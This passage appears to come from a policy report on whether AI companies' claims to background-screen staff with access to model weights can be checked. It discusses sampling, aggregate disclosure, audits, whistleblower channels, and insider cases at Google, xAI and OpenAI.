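| 5 | 44% | 23% | 3% |
| 10 | 19% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

The first row matters most because the company claims to have screened everyone, so a single exception makes the claim false. Even a sample of half the staff would miss a lone unscreened employee half the time. With only 200 people, the auditor may as well check them all. Sampling makes more sense for a claim like Amazon's, which covers every employee of a very large company, if the aim is to estimate how often the company skips a check.

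A sample also cannot correct a bad list, because the auditor will never pick someone who isn't on it.

### Figures that would protect privacy

The main legal limit is privacy. Individual records can include convictions or debts, and a company generally cannot release them to the public. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the records, and the company could publish only totals. The next table shows invented numbers to illustrate what such a disclosure might look like.

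| Figure on a given date | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Have weight access or can request it | 200 |
| Have passed the required check | 190 |
| Have no completed check, under a recorded exception | 7 |
| Have no completed check and no recorded exception | 3 |
| Passed their last check more than two years ago | 25 |

These five numbers would refute a claim that the company had screened everyone, but support a claim that it had screened 95 percent. They would also show that three people had access in breach of the company's own procedure, without revealing anyone's name or history. If a very small number might let colleagues guess who was meant, the company could report "fewer than five".

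The totals would be more specific than "personnel are screened", but readers would still have to take them on trust unless someone independent confirmed them.

### What the public documents show

No developer's framework contains figures like these. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that "independent assessments validate effectiveness" of its security, which it says addresses "personnel risks" among others. The framework doesn't include the results. If OpenAI's yearly review finds that it has failed to follow the EU Code, it promises to draw up a plan to fix the failure. It doesn't promise to publish the plan, so it could discover that it had skipped some checks and correct the problem without the public knowing.

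Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025 on a trust portal, a website where a company keeps its security documents. Soon afterward, one reader complained that the text was hard to copy or download, and used Claude to retrieve the file by intercepting the page's network traffic. Anyone could still read the framework on the screen, but text that is hard to copy is also harder to search and to compare with a later version, so outsiders are less likely to notice if Anthropic changes a sentence about staff.

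Even specialists who work with the companies have had to guess how secure they are. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working out how AI companies could reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and noted that none of this was publicly stated. RAND's benchmark first includes background checks at SL3, so we can't tell from her estimate whether most companies were running them.

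### Certificates and outside reviews

The full report of a SOC 2 Type II audit might contain the best existing evidence. If the audit covers screening, the outside firm might check the files of some recent hires for completed background checks. But companies usually show the full report only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential. The firm might also have drawn its sample from all new hires, which would reveal little about the few people who can access the model weights.

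An ISO 27001 certificate is less informative on this point because it does not give a completion rate. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that it makes the resulting documents available on its trust portal. It is also certified under ISO 42001, but that standard is about managing AI systems, not vetting engineers.

Anthropic also lets outsiders review its Risk Reports, which describe its safeguards. Since version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review, and the trust must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. Requiring their approval makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will look at staff.

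A reviewer who saw only the report could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning about insiders made sense, but would need the access list and the screening records to find out whether Anthropic had carried out the checks. No reviewer appears to have published a finding about those checks.

### What employees could reveal

An engineer who can open the weights and has never been screened could refute the claim by herself. She would probably know she hadn't been screened, because background checks normally require a person's consent. An engineer who had been screened couldn't confirm the claim, because she wouldn't know whether all her colleagues had been. Someone who could see both the access list and the screening records could confirm or refute it.

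This makes staff reporting the easiest way to catch a false claim, but most of the channels the companies describe send reports to people inside the company. An employee may also see a problem that the channel doesn't cover. Anthropic's anonymous channel is for violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic did not commit to screening anyone in that policy's security standards from 2023 to 2025. It could have given an unscreened engineer full access to the weights without breaching those standards.

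If an employee knew that a public statement by OpenAI was false, they could report it to the EU's AI Office, which accepts reports from whistleblowers. But unless the employee also went public, the regulator might be the only outsider to find out.

### Regulators, embedded evaluators and audits

Regulators can demand records that other outsiders cannot see, but neither the European Commission nor California's attorney general appears to have published anything about whether a company screens its staff.

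Embedded evaluators and auditors may also get access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who would work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Illinois law will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. It is unclear whether either group will examine personnel.

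Evaluators who work inside a company could learn things that a document review would miss, such as whether engineers routinely approve each other's requests without reading them. But if their job is to test models, they may have no right to see staff screening records, and the company would have legitimate privacy reasons to refuse access. Their terms of access would need to mention those records explicitly.

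If the Illinois audits test whether a developer follows its published framework, auditors could ask OpenAI to prove that its personnel "are screened". They would have no screening claim to test at Meta, whose framework does not mention screening. That kind of audit would reward companies for leaving screening out of their frameworks, unless the law also set a minimum.

A government could also do the screening itself, as it does for security clearances. Its records would then be independent of the company, which could no longer skip a check unnoticed. But Thiergart considers US clearance processes too slow for the AI industry, which employs many people who are not US citizens, and says the industry needs a new system.

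### Linwei Ding at Google

Criminal cases against insiders also provide evidence, because prosecutors can obtain records that a company would not publish. The most detailed is that of Linwei Ding, an engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. He copied text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files. The department's first *Indictment* (2024) had put the number at more than 500.

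The files described Google's AI chips, the systems built from them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The trade secrets described in the charges do not include model weights. Ding took knowledge of how to build and run the machines that train models, which is closer to what RAND calls algorithmic insights.

Less than a month after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China and helped the start-up raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company there, and he did not tell Google about either company.

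Google noticed a different set of uploads in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google later learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive, and then discovered the earlier uploads around 29 December, 19 months after the first one.

The indictment describes Google's controls on staff in more detail than its safety framework does. At the time of the thefts, Google:

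- logged employees' activity on its network, including file transfers;
- ran software that monitored certain transfers of data out of the network;
- compared building-entry records with the location of logins, and alerted its security team when they did not match;
- restricted network access for employees who travelled to countries including China;
- limited the most sensitive files to people whose jobs required them.

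Ding had permission to see files about the data centres, so the last control did not stop him. Google found the old uploads by searching his past network activity, so its systems had recorded the theft but nobody had recognised it. A company could therefore truthfully claim to log what its staff do and still miss a theft for more than a year.

Ding also asked another employee to scan his badge at the office while he was in China. The employee did so on three days, making it look as though Ding was at work. Two-party control could fail in the same way, because it also depends on a colleague questioning a request instead of doing a favour.

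The indictment does not list a background check among Google's protections. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so prosecutors had a reason to list measures that would help prove this. The omission is only weak evidence that Google did not check Ding, because prosecutors may have had enough other measures to cite.

An ordinary check in 2019 would probably not have helped, because the thefts began three years later. Repeat screening, which RAND recommends, might have helped, because a question about outside work would have forced Ding to disclose the Chinese companies or lie about them.

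### The verdict and the appeal

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because there was not enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit China's government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the theft convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

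On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered him to pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the fine at $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

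Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded "state-compromised" insiders from its ASL-3 standard, but the acquittal suggests that such insiders may be hard to identify. Although prosecutors had Ding's messages and travel records, they did not prove beyond a reasonable doubt at an 11-day trial that he was linked to the state. A company trying to decide whether a theft fell within its own standard might have the same difficulty.

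### xAI's lawsuits over Grok

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. The next month xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had hired several xAI employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information.

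Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had shown only that eight of its employees left for OpenAI around the same time. xAI amended its complaint to focus on Li, and in June Lin dismissed that version permanently. OpenAI denied having any xAI secrets and said that Li had never worked for OpenAI, according to Konduparty (2026).

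Lin ruled on what OpenAI did and knew, so her decision doesn't establish whether Li took anything. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the suit against OpenAI concerned confidential information, including source code. The article does not mention model weights.

The case provides little evidence about how xAI screens its staff. The alleged motive was a new job at a competitor, which a check when xAI hired Li could not have predicted. Measures for departing employees, such as cutting off access promptly and reviewing recent downloads, would be more relevant, but developers hardly mention them in their frameworks.

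The June ruling may help companies that do screen candidates. xAI had presented OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects as an attempt to obtain secrets. Lin considered such questions a routine part of hiring, and warned that if they were treated as attempts to obtain secrets, employers might risk liability whenever they asked about a candidate's past work. Checking someone's employment history involves similar questions.

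### A recording device at OpenAI

The main case of 2026 involves OpenAI, which had announced a framework in which it said it screened its staff. A little over four months later, on 30 September, someone found a recording device in one of the company's executive conference rooms. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

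OpenAI dismissed the employee accused of placing the recording device. The company said the device was designed to evade detection and that it had evidence he planned to place others around the building. It also said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The criminal complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

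These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Alfozan had a one-way ticket out of the United States, according to a filing and the headline of Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026). A judge ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors pointed to his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

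If the allegations are true, the engineer avoided every control on access to the weights by targeting what people said aloud. An approval system and limits on outgoing data would not have stopped him. Anthropic's 2024 list of planned safeguards included regular sweeps of its offices with equipment that detects hidden surveillance devices, and such sweeps might have stopped him. The conference room at OpenAI had no security camera when the device was installed.

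OpenAI's statement to the press, as Tucker quotes it, doesn't mention whether the company had screened Alfozan, what any check covered, or whether he had access to model weights.

### Why a theft doesn't refute a screening claim

None of these cases has publicly shown that an employee took model weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public learns of a theft only if the company detects it and either reports it or takes it to court. Google took 19 months to notice the theft of more than 1,000 files.

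None of the cases refutes a claim about screening either. To refute the claim that a company has screened everyone with access to model weights, someone would have to show that a person had access without having passed the required check. A theft alone doesn't show this, because the thief may have had no access to the weights, or may have passed the check and stolen anyway, perhaps because their circumstances changed afterwards.

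The earlier example, in which 10 of the 200 people with access are unscreened, shows how weak the inference is. If each unscreened person is twice as likely to steal the weights as a screened colleague, and one of the 200 steals them, there is about a 90 percent chance that the thief had passed the check, because most people had. If unscreened people were five times as likely to steal, the chance would still be about 79 percent.

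A theft is better evidence about a company's monitoring than about its screening. If a company claimed to detect large transfers of confidential files within days, a case like Ding's could contradict it, because the court records give the dates of the uploads and of their discovery. Screening records are less likely to come out in court, since a prosecutor can prove theft without them. Alfozan's screening records might come out if his case goes to trial and either side has a reason to raise how OpenAI hired him.
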